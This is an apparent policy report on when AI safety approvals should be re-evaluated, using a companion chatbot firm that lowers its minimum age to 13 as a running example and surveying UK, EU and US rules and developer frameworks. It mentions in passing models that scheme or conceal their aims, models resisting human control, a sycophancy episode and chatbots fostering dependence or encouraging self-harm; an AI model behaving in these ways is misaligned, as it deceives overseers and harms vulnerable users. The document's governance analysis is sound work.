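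Staged release works better for a fleet of vehicles than for a companion chatbot used by teenagers. It limits how many people a fault can reach, but the first users are still test subjects. Some harms, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, may also not appear until after the first stage ends.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Aviation, rail and nuclear operators keep a safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends the same for AI, with explicit limits on the model version, capabilities and setting the case covers. Google DeepMind had limited its case to "immediate successors" of the model within four months, which is more than many approvals offer. But the reviewers considered this limit informal because it was not tied to anything measurable.

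They also raised a problem that the rocket and the fuel monitor did not have. Google DeepMind's argument depended on its model lacking certain abilities, including awareness of its own situation. Some of these abilities make a model more useful, so the developer would be working to add them while relying on a safety case that assumed the model lacked them. A companion chatbot firm could have a similar problem if its approval assumes short conversations while its product team tries to make people stay longer.

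Changes may also come from another company. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that many applications run on models that suppliers can update without notice. The owner of such an application cannot ensure that it keeps using the version it tested. At a minimum, the owner needs to learn about each update and know which of its safety claims depended on the old model.

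One way to deal with such changes is to make approvals expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that assurance last only while its assumptions hold, using either a time limit or a certificate that is automatically downgraded after a significant change. Claims about company governance might need a check once or twice a year, while those that depend on settings or users' behaviour would need continuous monitoring. It also warns auditors against overreacting. If every weekly update suspended an approval, the staff handling the alerts would soon learn to dismiss them.

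Automation would reduce that workload, but *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people who manage the changes. AI can undermine all three assumptions, because it may alter the system, select or summarise the evidence, and make changes faster than people can review them. If the same kind of model runs the chatbot, grades its replies and updates its safety case, one blind spot could affect all three tasks, much as one conversion error shut down both of Ariane 5's guidance units.

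Researchers mostly agree that safety cases are useful for AI, but much of the work still consists of proposals. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes that developers rebuild their safety cases on methods from established safety-critical industries. Its worked example covers models that conceal their aims and could help with weapons of mass destruction, which are very different risks from those of a teenager talking to an AI companion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists when and how to update a case after release as one of the questions that still need research.

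It also gives open-ended use as a reason AI harm is hard to predict. Ariane 5's engineers could calculate the flight path before launch, and a device maker can list the conditions its product treats, but the chatbot firm can't list everything a 13-year-old might type. The firm can write down that users' conversations should resemble those in its tests, but someone still has to read enough real conversations to notice when they don't.

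## When law and company policy require a new assessment

An American manufacturer that wants to sell an adult medical device for use on children must normally get a new FDA review first. No regulator has that role for companion chatbots. The firm in the running example may still be required to do a new assessment when it lowers its age limit, depending on the country, what its chatbot can do besides talk, and the firm's own policies.

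### Data protection law in Britain

In Britain, the firm would have to start with Article 35 of the UK GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before a company begins data processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. The company judges the risk itself, and must take advice from its data protection officer if it has one. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) list of processing that needs a DPIA includes offering an online service directly to children. A firm that lowers its age limit to 13 would struggle to argue that it needs no assessment.

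Article 35 of the GDPR allows a single data protection impact assessment (DPIA) to cover several processing operations only if they are similar and "present similar high risks". The firm might argue that its earlier DPIA already covers teenagers' use of the chatbot, because the firm would be storing the same kind of messages on the same servers. It can use its code to show that the operations are similar, but it has no evidence that the risks are similar because it has never tested the chatbot with teenagers.

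Article 35 also requires a company to review an old assessment "where necessary", and at least when the risk of the processing changes. Read literally, this requirement is narrow, because the review checks whether the company processes data in the way its DPIA describes. A company whose DPIA refers only to "customers" could lower its minimum age and still match that description.

The regulator reads the duty more broadly. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* (2018) includes a checklist on which organisations confirm that they do a new DPIA if the nature, scope, context or purposes of the processing change. Admitting children plausibly changes the scope and context. The ICO's *What is a DPIA* adds events outside the company as reasons for a review, such as a new security flaw or new public concern about the vulnerability of a particular group. On that reading, news stories about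 teenagers harmed by companion chatbots should prompt a review even if the firm has changed nothing.

This is guidance, and the statute doesn't specify how large a change in risk must be to require a review or how soon the review must follow. Snap revised its assessment three times under the same article without correcting its wrong rating for teenagers.

### Significant changes under the Online Safety Act

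The *Online Safety Act 2023* specifies more precisely when a new assessment is required. It applies to search services and to online services where users can share content with each other. If children are likely to use such a service, the provider must carry out a new children's risk assessment before making any significant change to the service's design or operation. The assessment must include the number of children in different age groups and consider the risk to each group separately, so a provider can't rely on a finding about 17-year-olds to assess the risk to 13-year-olds.

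Ofcom's *Children’s Risk Assessment Guidance and Children’s Risk Profiles* (2025) explains what makes a change significant, which the section of the Act that creates this duty does not. The guidance comes close to describing the running example. Under the guidance, a change is very likely to be significant if it alters the kind of users the provider expects, "particularly the age groups or volume of children". Other examples include adding generative AI to a service and changing the wording or layout of a safety notice. Snap did both in 2023, before the duty applied. Buying another company can also count if it changes the core product that children use.

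Whether a change requires a new assessment also depends on the size of the service. Ofcom considers that a fairly minor change to a large service is likely to have a significant impact, while a small service might need a much bigger change to have the same effect. Very minor or routine changes need no new assessment. The new assessment only has to cover the effects of the proposed change, but Ofcom warns that this may mean assessing the whole service again.

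The provider decides whether a change is significant and doesn't need Ofcom's approval to make it. But it must keep a record of each assessment, and Ofcom can investigate later. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a small start-up could be fined several years' income. Such a firm has good reason to reassess in doubtful cases, if it expects Ofcom to notice.

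### New assessments without new tests

A provider that has to redo its risk assessment may not have to test its product again. Ofcom divides evidence into core inputs, which every provider should consider, and enhanced inputs, for cases where the core ones are not enough. Core inputs are things the provider should already have, such as users' complaints, data about users and Ofcom's risk profiles. Product testing is an enhanced input, along with expert advice, research on children's behaviour and outside audits.

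A firm about to admit its first 13-year-olds has no complaints from users that age, so its core evidence about them is thin, and Ofcom's guidance would push it towards enhanced inputs. The firm could hire a child psychologist and commission a literature review without ever sending the chatbot a message that a teenager might write. It is unclear whether Ofcom would accept such an assessment as "suitable and sufficient", the standard in the Act. Ofcom does advise providers to choose the higher risk level when the evidence is inconclusive. If the firm follows that advice, its lack of teenage tests counts against it, as missing evidence should in a safety review.

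The quality of the assessment also affects which safeguards the provider must adopt. Section 12 of the Act, *Safety duties protecting children*, requires a provider to manage the risks to children in different age groups that its most recent assessment identified. If a stale assessment leaves out a risk, the section 12 duty does not cover it.

The assessment mainly covers harmful content, so it suits a video feed better than a companion chatbot. Ofcom's most serious category contains pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. A second category has eight more kinds of content, including bullying. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is in neither. Providers must also assess any other content that poses a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK, and Ofcom has already named content that promotes hopelessness and despair.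 Dependence seems hard to fit here, because no single message saying "I missed you today" is likely to do significant harm, and the harm, if there is any, builds up over months. However, the Act also requires providers to consider how features that increase children's use of a service affect the risk, so a careful assessor could examine dependence there.

### Minors who arrive without a decision

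The duty to reassess beforehand covers changes that the provider proposes. If teenagers start using a service without such a change, the provider has a weaker duty to take "appropriate steps" to keep the assessment up to date, and the section sets no general deadline for this. A provider could watch the user numbers given in Ofcom's guidance. Having between 100,000 and 1 million children among a service's monthly UK users is one sign of medium impact, and having more than 1 million is a sign of high impact. A service could grow from 90,000 to 110,000 such users without the provider proposing any change. However, Ofcom doesn't consider user numbers alone strong evidence of risk.

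This probably concerned the firm in the running example even while its minimum age was 18. The *Children's access assessments guidance* says a provider may conclude that children cannot access its service only if it uses age verification or age estimation that normally keeps them out. Asking for a date of birth is not enough. Without effective age checks, the provider has to consider whether a significant number of children use the service, or whether it is the kind of service likely to attract them. Because so many teenagers try companion chatbots, the firm would find it hard to defend answering no to both questions. For a service within the Act, a review that covered only adults would therefore probably have been too narrow from the start.

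According to Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*, a provider that concludes children are unlikely to use its service must reassess within a year, or sooner in some cases. Section 36 of the Act lists those cases as a planned change relevant to that conclusion, evidence that the age checks have become less effective, and evidence of a significant increase in the number of children using the service. Few other rules respond so directly to a change in the user population. But providers hold most of this evidence, and a provider that doesn't look for minors may not have any.

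The timetable has a gap that could favour firms that have never assessed the risks to children. A provider that newly concludes that children are likely to use its service has three months from that conclusion to complete its first children's risk assessment. A firm that had kept minors out with effective age checks and then lowered its limit to 13 might claim that it was doing a first assessment, and so let teenagers use its chatbot for weeks before the work was finished. A competitor that had already assessed the risks to 16-year-olds would have to finish its new assessment before admitting 13-year-olds. Ofcom might well reject the first firm's claim.

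### Chatbots outside the Online Safety Act

A bigger gap is that the Act may not apply to the firm at all. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it meets three conditions:

- People can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users.
- It does not search several websites or databases to produce its replies.
- It cannot generate pornographic content.

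A plain companion app, in which one person talks privately to one model, meets all of them. The Act would apply to the firm if it let users share their characters with each other or gave the chatbot web search, though neither feature has much to do with how well the chatbot replies to a distressed 13-year-old. My AI and Meta's characters differ because they are part of Snapchat and Instagram, which are user-to-user services.

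Separate rules on pornography can also apply to some companion chatbots. These rules require services that publish pornography to use highly effective age checks. The law firm Wiggin reports that Ofcom has opened an investigation into Novi Ltd, which provides a companion chatbot, over this requirement. The investigation covers who can access the service and does not examine how the chatbot behaves with its users.

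In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, ministers called the Act's application to generative AI "uneven" and proposed a power to extend it (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). The government obtained that power in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 and opened a consultation on how to use it on 8 December 2026. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) gives the example of Grok, a chatbot available both on the social network X and as a separate service. Ofcom could investigate X over sexualised images that Grok had made, but could not investigate the separate service in the same way.

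The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year. The regulations would make more chatbot providers assess the risk of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or encouragement of suicide. The original Act also requires providers to repeat that assessment before a significant change. But the proposals do not cover legal content that is harmful to children, so if the government adopts them as described, the firm could still lower its age limit without a children's risk assessment.

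A fixed age limit may make reassessment irrelevant for some products. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) announced that "romantic companion" chatbots would have to enforce a minimum age of 18, and that other chatbots would have to restrict similar intimate features for minors. A firm selling a romantic companion chatbot could then not admit 13-year-olds, however good its test results were, though a firm selling a friendship chatbot still could.

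The boundary between them may be hard to draw. The government's fuller statement, quoted by the law firm CMS (2026), refers to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". A chatbot that professes love but never mentions sex might have no such features. In July the government added mandatory breaks for users under 18, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026). The wider package also includes a social media ban for under-16s. In its *Fact sheet* (2026) on the package, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport expects the first regulations to reach Parliament by the end of 2026 and the changes to take effect in spring 2027.

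### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's GDPR contains essentially the same Article 35, so firms in the EU have much the same duty to do a DPIA. The EU's AI Act also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements, when such a system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified in advance are exempt, an approach similar to the FDA's predetermined plans.

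Whether opening a system to a new age group counts as a substantial modification depends heavily on how the provider originally described its purpose. The Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the provider described the system there as being for adults, there is a strong case that opening it to teenagers is a substantial modification. If the provider wrote only that it is for "users", it can argue that the purpose is unchanged. The other half of the definition of substantial modification would then apply, which is whether the system still complies with the Act. The answer could still be no, because the Act's risk management rules require the provider to consider whether the system is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18. But a vague description gives the provider more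 room to avoid the question. The provider makes the first judgement, and for many high-risk uses it also carries out the conformity assessment itself.

This has little practical effect on the running example, because the high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, but not companionship. The list does include emotion recognition, but the Act defines it by biometric data, which excludes a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words but may include one that infers it from a trembling voice. AI in a toy can also be high-risk if product safety law requires an independent body to assess the toy. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

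The AI Act already bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age in a way that materially distorts their behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A companion chatbot that manipulated lonely 13-year-olds into staying online might break this rule, but the ban doesn't require the company to test for such manipulation before admitting users that young.

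### Model reports under the EU's Code of Practice

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Its safety chapter applies only to the most powerful of these models. A developer that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, are acceptable.

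The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. The Code's examples are unusually close to the idea of a stale approval:

- The model's capabilities have changed, for instance through further training or new tools.
- Its use, or the way other systems build on it, has changed materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred.
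- New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests.

A developer making a deliberate change must finish updating the report before releasing that change. It also updates the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

A sudden influx of teenagers could be a material change in use. But the Code requires the update only if the change undermines the case on systemic risk, and the risks that every signatory must assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Only manipulation is obviously relevant to a companion chatbot, and the Code is concerned with manipulation on a very large scale. The Code therefore has a good trigger for reviewing stale approvals, but it applies to a different set of risks.

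### American laws on companion chatbots

American states have mostly specified safeguards and left the evidence up to the companies. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by JCOTS, a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. New York was first, in 2025, requiring operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. California's SB 243, which followed that year, requires a protocol to prevent companion chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and prohibits sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. Operators must also remind minors every three hours to take a break, and tell them that they are not talking to a human.

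Many later proposals follow SB 243, and JCOTS lists the provisions that most of them share. These include crisis referrals, limits on manipulative design, stricter protections for minors and enforcement by the state's attorney general. The list does not include a duty to repeat a safety evaluation. The closest provision is a report, typically annual, on safety metrics and adverse incidents, which is due on a set date whether or not the users have changed.

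Once the firm knowingly admits 13-year-olds, SB 243 requires it to give them the notices and the break reminders. The provisions that JCOTS describes do not require the firm to find out how often the chatbot mishandles their distress or whether they take the breaks. These protections also depend on the firm knowing that a user is a minor, so a 14-year-old whom the age prediction has mistaken for an adult may get none of them.

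This approach has some merit because a break reminder doesn't depend on an old test result, and an attorney general can check for one in an afternoon, whereas judging a risk assessment takes expertise that few states have. Even so, JCOTS is not very confident about enforcement, because attorneys general are often short of resources, terms such as "reasonable efforts" are vague, and the long list of exemptions might cover mainstream chatbots. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after changes made at the industry's request.

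One option from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) would have companies file an assessment of emotional and relational risks with the state's behavioural health department. The outline doesn't name any event that would require a new assessment. Unless a later bill added one, a company could file an assessment for adults and then admit teenagers without filing another.

Congress had passed no chatbot law when JCOTS wrote in August 2026. The KIDS Act had advanced furthest, having passed the House, and would require crisis resources for minors and break reminders after three hours. The GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions and require operators to verify users' ages, so under it the firm could not lawfully lower its age limit. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health and stop states from passing laws on the same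 matters. JCOTS's summaries of these bills mention no duty to reassess a chatbot when its users change.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies, including Meta, Snap, OpenAI and Character.AI's owner, to provide information about companion chatbots. Among other things, the FTC asked what they had done to evaluate the chatbots' safety and to limit harm to children and teenagers. Such an inquiry can reveal old evaluations, but it does not require companies to carry out new ones. The answers might show whether Character.AI ever tested its first model for teenagers. Eleven months after the order, JCOTS described the inquiry without reporting any findings.

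### Triggers in the frontier safety frameworks

Developers of the most powerful models also publish frameworks for deciding when to test for extreme dangers. In principle, these frameworks could require a company to reassess a model before offering it to teenagers, even where no law does.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. It requires an evaluation before the release of a new frontier model or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability. It also requires one when OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys an existing model, if the change means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

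The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set two numerical triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. The other was six months' worth of further training and other improvements since the last assessment. In 2026, Anthropic replaced this version with one that relies more on regular risk reports.

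In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version has capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also addresses models that might resist human control. When a model reaches certain thresholds, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model.

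These companies revise their frameworks often, so a number from 2025 may no longer bind anyone. The basic design has changed less, and it has little to do with who the users are. Lowering an age limit adds no computing power and gives the model no new ability. Adding a new age group is certainly a change in deployment, but OpenAI's clause on deployment seems unlikely to require a new assessment, because a finding that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon is just as valid when the user is 14.

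Harmful manipulation comes closest to being an exception. Google DeepMind defines its threshold for this risk as severe, large-scale harm in high-stakes settings, which is far from an AI companion that makes some of its users dependent. Still, teenagers may be easier to manipulate than the adults who usually take part in manipulation experiments. If so, giving teenagers access to a model could matter even under a framework about catastrophes, though the published triggers for a new assessment do not mention such a change.

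A company should not have to repeat its tests for biological weapons every time it edits a sign-up page, so it is reasonable to keep these subjects apart. The important question is whether its other policies require a new assessment when the age range of its users changes.

OpenAI covers minors in its rules for model behaviour, its age prediction and the under-18 tests in its system cards. In the published cards, those tests accompany a new model. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to block releases over behaviour problems, but opening an existing model to younger users may not count as a release. Anthropic limits its own Claude app to adults and requires other organisations that offer Claude to minors to add safeguards. That leaves the decision to the organisation that knows who its users are, an arrangement that didn't work well with FoloToy's bear. Google reports child safety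 tests in its Gemini documentation, also model by model.

The frameworks leave age to other policies, which set sometimes demanding standards for minors. At least in their published form, those policies don't commit companies to evaluating an existing model again when its users become younger. A small firm that builds a companion on someone else's model may have no policy for minors.

### The triggers side by side

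| Instrument | Event that triggers reassessment | Before release? | Who decides | Does a new age group count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, Article 35 | New high-risk processing, or a change in risk | Yes for new processing; no set time for a review | The company, with its data protection officer's advice | Very likely if the service is offered to children |
| Online Safety Act, children's risk assessment | A significant change in design or operation | Yes | The provider; Ofcom can investigate later | Yes, under Ofcom's guidance, but many standalone chatbots are outside the Act |
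| Online Safety Act, access assessment | One year, a relevant change, weaker age checks or many more children | Yes for planned changes | The provider; Ofcom can investigate later | Yes, if it affects whether children are likely to use the service |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | Yes, once the duties apply in 2027 and 2028 | The provider first, in some cases an outside assessor | Only if it alters the intended purpose or compliance; most companions are not high-risk |
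| EU Code of Practice | The case on systemic risk is materially undermined; six months for the most capable models | Yes for deliberate changes | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Only if it affects systemic risk |
| SB 243 and similar state laws | None among the common provisions; periodic reports | No | Not applicable | It brings added safeguards but no new evaluation |
| OpenAI's framework (2025) | A new frontier model, a large gain in capability or a significant change in deployment | Yes | OpenAI | Not by itself |
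| Anthropic's policy (2025, since replaced) | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Yes for a notably more capable model | Anthropic | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | A model approaches or reaches a capability threshold | Yes, at certain thresholds | Google DeepMind | No |

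## Which changes should force a new evaluation, and what it should contain

Existing rules would seldom require the firm in the running example to retest its chatbot before admitting 13-year-olds, so the firm would need its own re-evaluation triggers. These are events, measured thresholds or dates that require a new safety evaluation. The firm should choose them before it plans any launch, because a team with a launch date has a reason to call every change minor.

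### Seven triggers

Other fields have similar lists. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H*, part of a framework for assessing AI in criminal justice, calls for a new, full assessment from vendors if an update changes a system's core functions, if the system is applied to new uses or populations, or if errors, bias or new laws emerge. For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a safety claim can lapse "without an obvious failure" and includes new users among the causes. The table adapts these lists to a companion chatbot.

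| Trigger | Kind | Why the old approval may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| A new age group or other vulnerable group | Event | The conversations, the chatbot's behaviour and the grading standard may all differ |
| Evidence that actual users differ from the approved ones | Threshold | The review did not cover some of the people now using the chatbot |
| A new use or feature | Event | People may ask for different things, stay longer or suffer more from a bad reply |
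| A new model or safeguard | Event | The old scores describe a different system |
| A serious incident | Event | It may expose a fault that the tests missed |
| New evidence of harm | Event | Reviewers may have graded a harmful kind of reply as safe |
| An expiry date | Calendar | Small changes may have added up without anyone noticing |

"Other vulnerable group" would cover a decision to advertise the chatbot to recently bereaved people, even though they are adults like the original testers. The firm also has to define a serious incident in advance. It might count any credible report that a user attempted suicide after the chatbot encouraged it, without waiting for proof that the chatbot caused the attempt.

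Event triggers are useful because most take effect before a launch and anyone can check whether the event happened, but they miss gradual change. A voice, a daily greeting and a longer memory might each look minor, yet together they could turn something people use occasionally into a constant companion. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which governs changes to railways, addresses this by requiring a company to take into account recent safety-related changes that it had individually judged insignificant. Event triggers would also miss changes in the continually learning models that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes.

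Threshold triggers can catch gradual change if the firm measures the right thing. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping certified AI systems under continuous review, makes re-evaluation mandatory when a confirmed reading falls below a set level or differs significantly from the certified baseline. Suppose the firm's approval assumes that at most 1% of its users are minors. Each month, the firm picks 1,000 accounts at random and asks the holders for stronger proof of age. If exactly 1% of users are minors, it would find ten on average, and an alarm set at 16 would go off by chance in about 5% of months. If the true share is 3%, the alarm would go off more than 99% of the time. Some people will refuse the check, and minors have more reason to refuse than adults, so the firm should also treat a rise in refusals as a warning.

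A threshold triggers a new evaluation only for changes the firm measures, and only after they have begun. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes a related criticism of Google DeepMind's framework: if a developer tests when it notices a jump in ability, the jump may already be too large for its safeguards. The paper recommends testing at frequent, regular intervals instead.

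An expiry date forces a new evaluation even if no one notices a change. In *R-BED*, a proposed method for linking test evidence to release decisions, Srivastava (2026) suggests a maximum of 90 days for approvals that need the closest monitoring and a year for those that need the least. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day, it stays in place for six months on average under a yearly expiry and about six weeks under a 90-day one. These delays are long for a dangerous fault. Firms may also renew approvals without a meaningful review, and Snap's four early assessments show how little a new date can mean. The firm should therefore follow Srivastava's rule of treating an expired approval as no approval, and should not let an approval outlast the evidence for it.

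### Four levels of response

The Council on Criminal Justice asks for a full assessment whenever any of its triggers occurs. This rule is simple and hard to evade, but it would require the same assessment for a small repair to a filter as for adding a new age group, and a firm might put off the repair. Srivastava instead grades the response by the size of the change and by how much a piece of evidence depends on the changed component. A major change to a critical component invalidates the evidence, while a tiny change to a peripheral one has no effect. Srivastava presents these grades as untested defaults. The components named include models, prompts, tools and memory but not users, so the chatbot firm would have to add its users to the list.

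| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded reason for no new work | The change affects no assumption behind the approval | A new colour scheme |
| Regrading old transcripts | The grading standard has changed, but the users and system have not | New research shows that a common kind of flattery harms adults |
| New tests of the affected part | The change affects a part that the firm can identify and test | A new language |
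| A full review before release | The users have changed, or the change affects many claims at once | A minimum age of 13 instead of 18 |

American nuclear regulation is a good model for recording the reason. eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments* lets a reactor's owner alter it without prior approval if the alteration needs no change to the licence's technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria, such as more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or the possibility of a new type of accident. The owner must keep a written evaluation explaining this judgement. The chatbot firm's note should likewise say more than "no effect on safety". It should name the assumptions checked and the person who checked them, so that a later reviewer can disagree with something specific.

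Regrading fits best when the firm has learned something new about its existing replies to its current users. If many of the replies now fail, the firm needs to correct the behaviour and test the result.

When a firm doesn't know which response fits, it should choose the more demanding one. Srivastava likewise requires a new test after any change larger than a patch when nobody has written down what the evidence depends on.

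### A lower age limit and a new language

Lowering the age limit to 13 calls for a full review, and the limit should stay at 18 until the chatbot passes. The European Commission's railway rules would probably lead to the same result, because they require one body to accept another's approval of a system only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions. A full review need not repeat every test, since the firm can keep its security audit and use paediatric extrapolation to apply some adult results to younger users.

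If the firm instead keeps the limit at 18 and finds from its monthly sample that 3% of its users are minors, it has no launch to delay, so it has to act while the review is under way. It could perhaps apply teenage protections to accounts that may belong to minors and switch off romantic role-play until it confirms that the user is an adult. In Srivastava's scheme, evidence awaiting a new test can support the existing release until a fixed deadline but can't support any expansion. The same arrangement would suit the firm here, because it would have time to test but couldn't add a voice feature or enter a new market in the meantime.

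Suppose next that the firm offers the chatbot in Spanish, still only to adults. Regrading can't help because there are no Spanish transcripts. A full review seems excessive if the model, the features and the type of customer haven't changed. The firm should test the parts that depend on language: whether the filters recognise slang for drugs or self-harm, whether the chatbot understands an indirect sign of despair, and whether the crisis line it gives has Spanish-speaking staff. Mock and colleagues say that future tests for teenagers should cover multilingual conversations, so an English score is weak evidence that the Spanish version is safe.

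The firm would need the heavier response if it launched in Mexico, where crisis services and laws are different. It would also need it if the first month's sample showed that the Spanish-speaking users were much younger than the others, because regardless of what the firm had called the project, it would then have a new user population.

### What a minor-safety evaluation should contain

The evaluation should begin with a grading standard for each age group, perhaps 13 to 15 and 16 to 17. A frank answer about contraception may suit a 17-year-old, while the same question from a 13-year-old may call for checking whether an older person is involved. The firm needs to settle such cases before it sees any scores, because experts disagree about them. Three clinicians independently rated each of 30 conversations for Mock and colleagues, and their agreement was only 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.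 They found it hard, for instance, to balance asking about risk directly against raising worries the teenager did not have.

Mock and colleagues still provide the best available model for this work. Their clinicians had between 2 and 26 years' experience. For each case, one clinician described the teenager, the situation, the available support and what a safe reply should include, and a second clinician checked it for realism. The team revised its criteria in 11 rounds. Evaluating a companion chatbot also requires specialists in ordinary child development, since clinicians mostly meet young people who are already in difficulty. Teenagers should check whether the messages sound like their own.

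The firm needs two sets of test conversations. One should match the mix of topics teenagers are likely to raise, to estimate how often failures will occur. The other should concentrate on dangerous situations, to find failures that would rarely appear in the first set. As a rough guide to scale, Mock and colleagues tested each chatbot in about 900 conversations with no added instructions and about 900 more with the teen prompt.

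Many of these conversations should be long, but the right length is uncertain. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) settled on 20 turns after trying lengths from 10 to 30, because most conversations had fallen into a stable pattern by about turn 15. An AI model played the user, so the conversations may have stabilized partly because the simulated user ran out of things to say. Testers should also keep some accounts active for several weeks, because neither study covers how a relationship grows over months.

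The simulated teenager should react in more than one way to the same reply. When Mock and colleagues ran conversations without a teen prompt, failures related to emotional dependence were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined help from other people than when the teenager accepted it. With the prompt, the difference was only 1.6 points. A test in which the teenager always accepts help would miss both the problem and the evidence that instructions can reduce it.

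The firm should run these tests on the finished product. Torney observes in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that most evaluations send messages directly to the underlying model, bypassing the filters, memory and account settings that a teenager would encounter. Direct access lets the firm run thousands of conversations cheaply, but it should then repeat at least a sample of them through real accounts set to a teenager's age.

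**Crisis referral.** In Mock and colleagues' test, once a chatbot learns that a teenager is in immediate danger of suicide, its very next message has to point to emergency services or a crisis line. It must then go on urging the teenager to get help until the danger has passed. A chatbot that mentions help once and then changes the subject does not fully pass. The firm should include cases where the adult the chatbot suggests contacting is away or is the source of the danger. It should also count unnecessary referrals, because otherwise a chatbot that gave a hotline number in every reply would get a perfect score.

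**Romantic role-play and dependence.** Only two of Mock and colleagues' 22 criteria concern relationships with the chatbot, which is too few for a product sold as a companion. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) recommends examining whether companions encourage emotional dependence or manipulate users, as well as which topics they discuss. Testers might have the teenager say goodnight, ask whether the chatbot loves them, or say they would rather stay in with it than see friends. They should also let a friendly conversation drift towards romance, because a chatbot that refuses an explicit request may go along with each small step.

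**Age assurance and parental alerts.** The firm needs to know what share of minors its age checks miss, what share of adults they wrongly restrict and how long it takes to correct a mistake. For alerts, testers should first confirm that the parent's account is linked, then send the same messages from new and established accounts. The results of the ChatGPT for Teens tests could be disputed because the accounts differed in several ways at once.

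Someone has to set the pass marks before testing begins. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates a severe harm as high risk even when it is unlikely, and as unacceptable when it is any more likely than that. It also does not let good results elsewhere offset a severe failure. The firm should likewise require a separate pass on each severe harm.

Srivastava adds that a rate should pass only if the upper limit of its likely range is within the threshold. This is stricter than comparing the score with the pass mark. A chatbot that recognises 96 of 100 clear crises clears a 95% pass mark, but its true miss rate could be nearly 9%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5%, the firm would need 59 independent cases without a miss, 93 with one miss or 124 with two.

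If the chatbot passes the new evaluation, the firm should release it in stages and monitor it closely. The firm might first admit 1,000 users aged 16 and 17. If each has one conversation a day, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will happen about every ten days, and the firm may catch it if someone checks the logs for it. The chatbot must then pass a separate evaluation for each younger group. The firm must also decide in advance what would make it stop. Stopping could distress teenagers who have grown attached to the chatbot, so the firm should plan how to tell them and where to send those who need help.

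### When a new evaluation is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what the firm expects to gain from testing with what it will spend:

> Test if p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the approval no longer holds, and d is the chance that testing would reveal this if it were true. H is the harm the firm would avoid by acting on the result, and C is the cost of the testing and the delay. Suppose targeted tests cost $30,000 and would find an existing problem half the time, while a full review costs $300,000 and would find it 80% of the time. These figures and those in the table are invented.

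| Change | p | H | Expected benefit of targeted tests | Expected benefit of a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age falls to 13 | 50% | $5 million | $1.25 million | $2 million |
| Spanish version for adults | 10% | $1 million | $50,000 | $80,000 |

For the Spanish version, targeted tests are worth their cost but a full review is not. For the lower age limit, both are worth their cost, but the full review is the better choice because it adds $750,000 in expected benefit for an extra $270,000.

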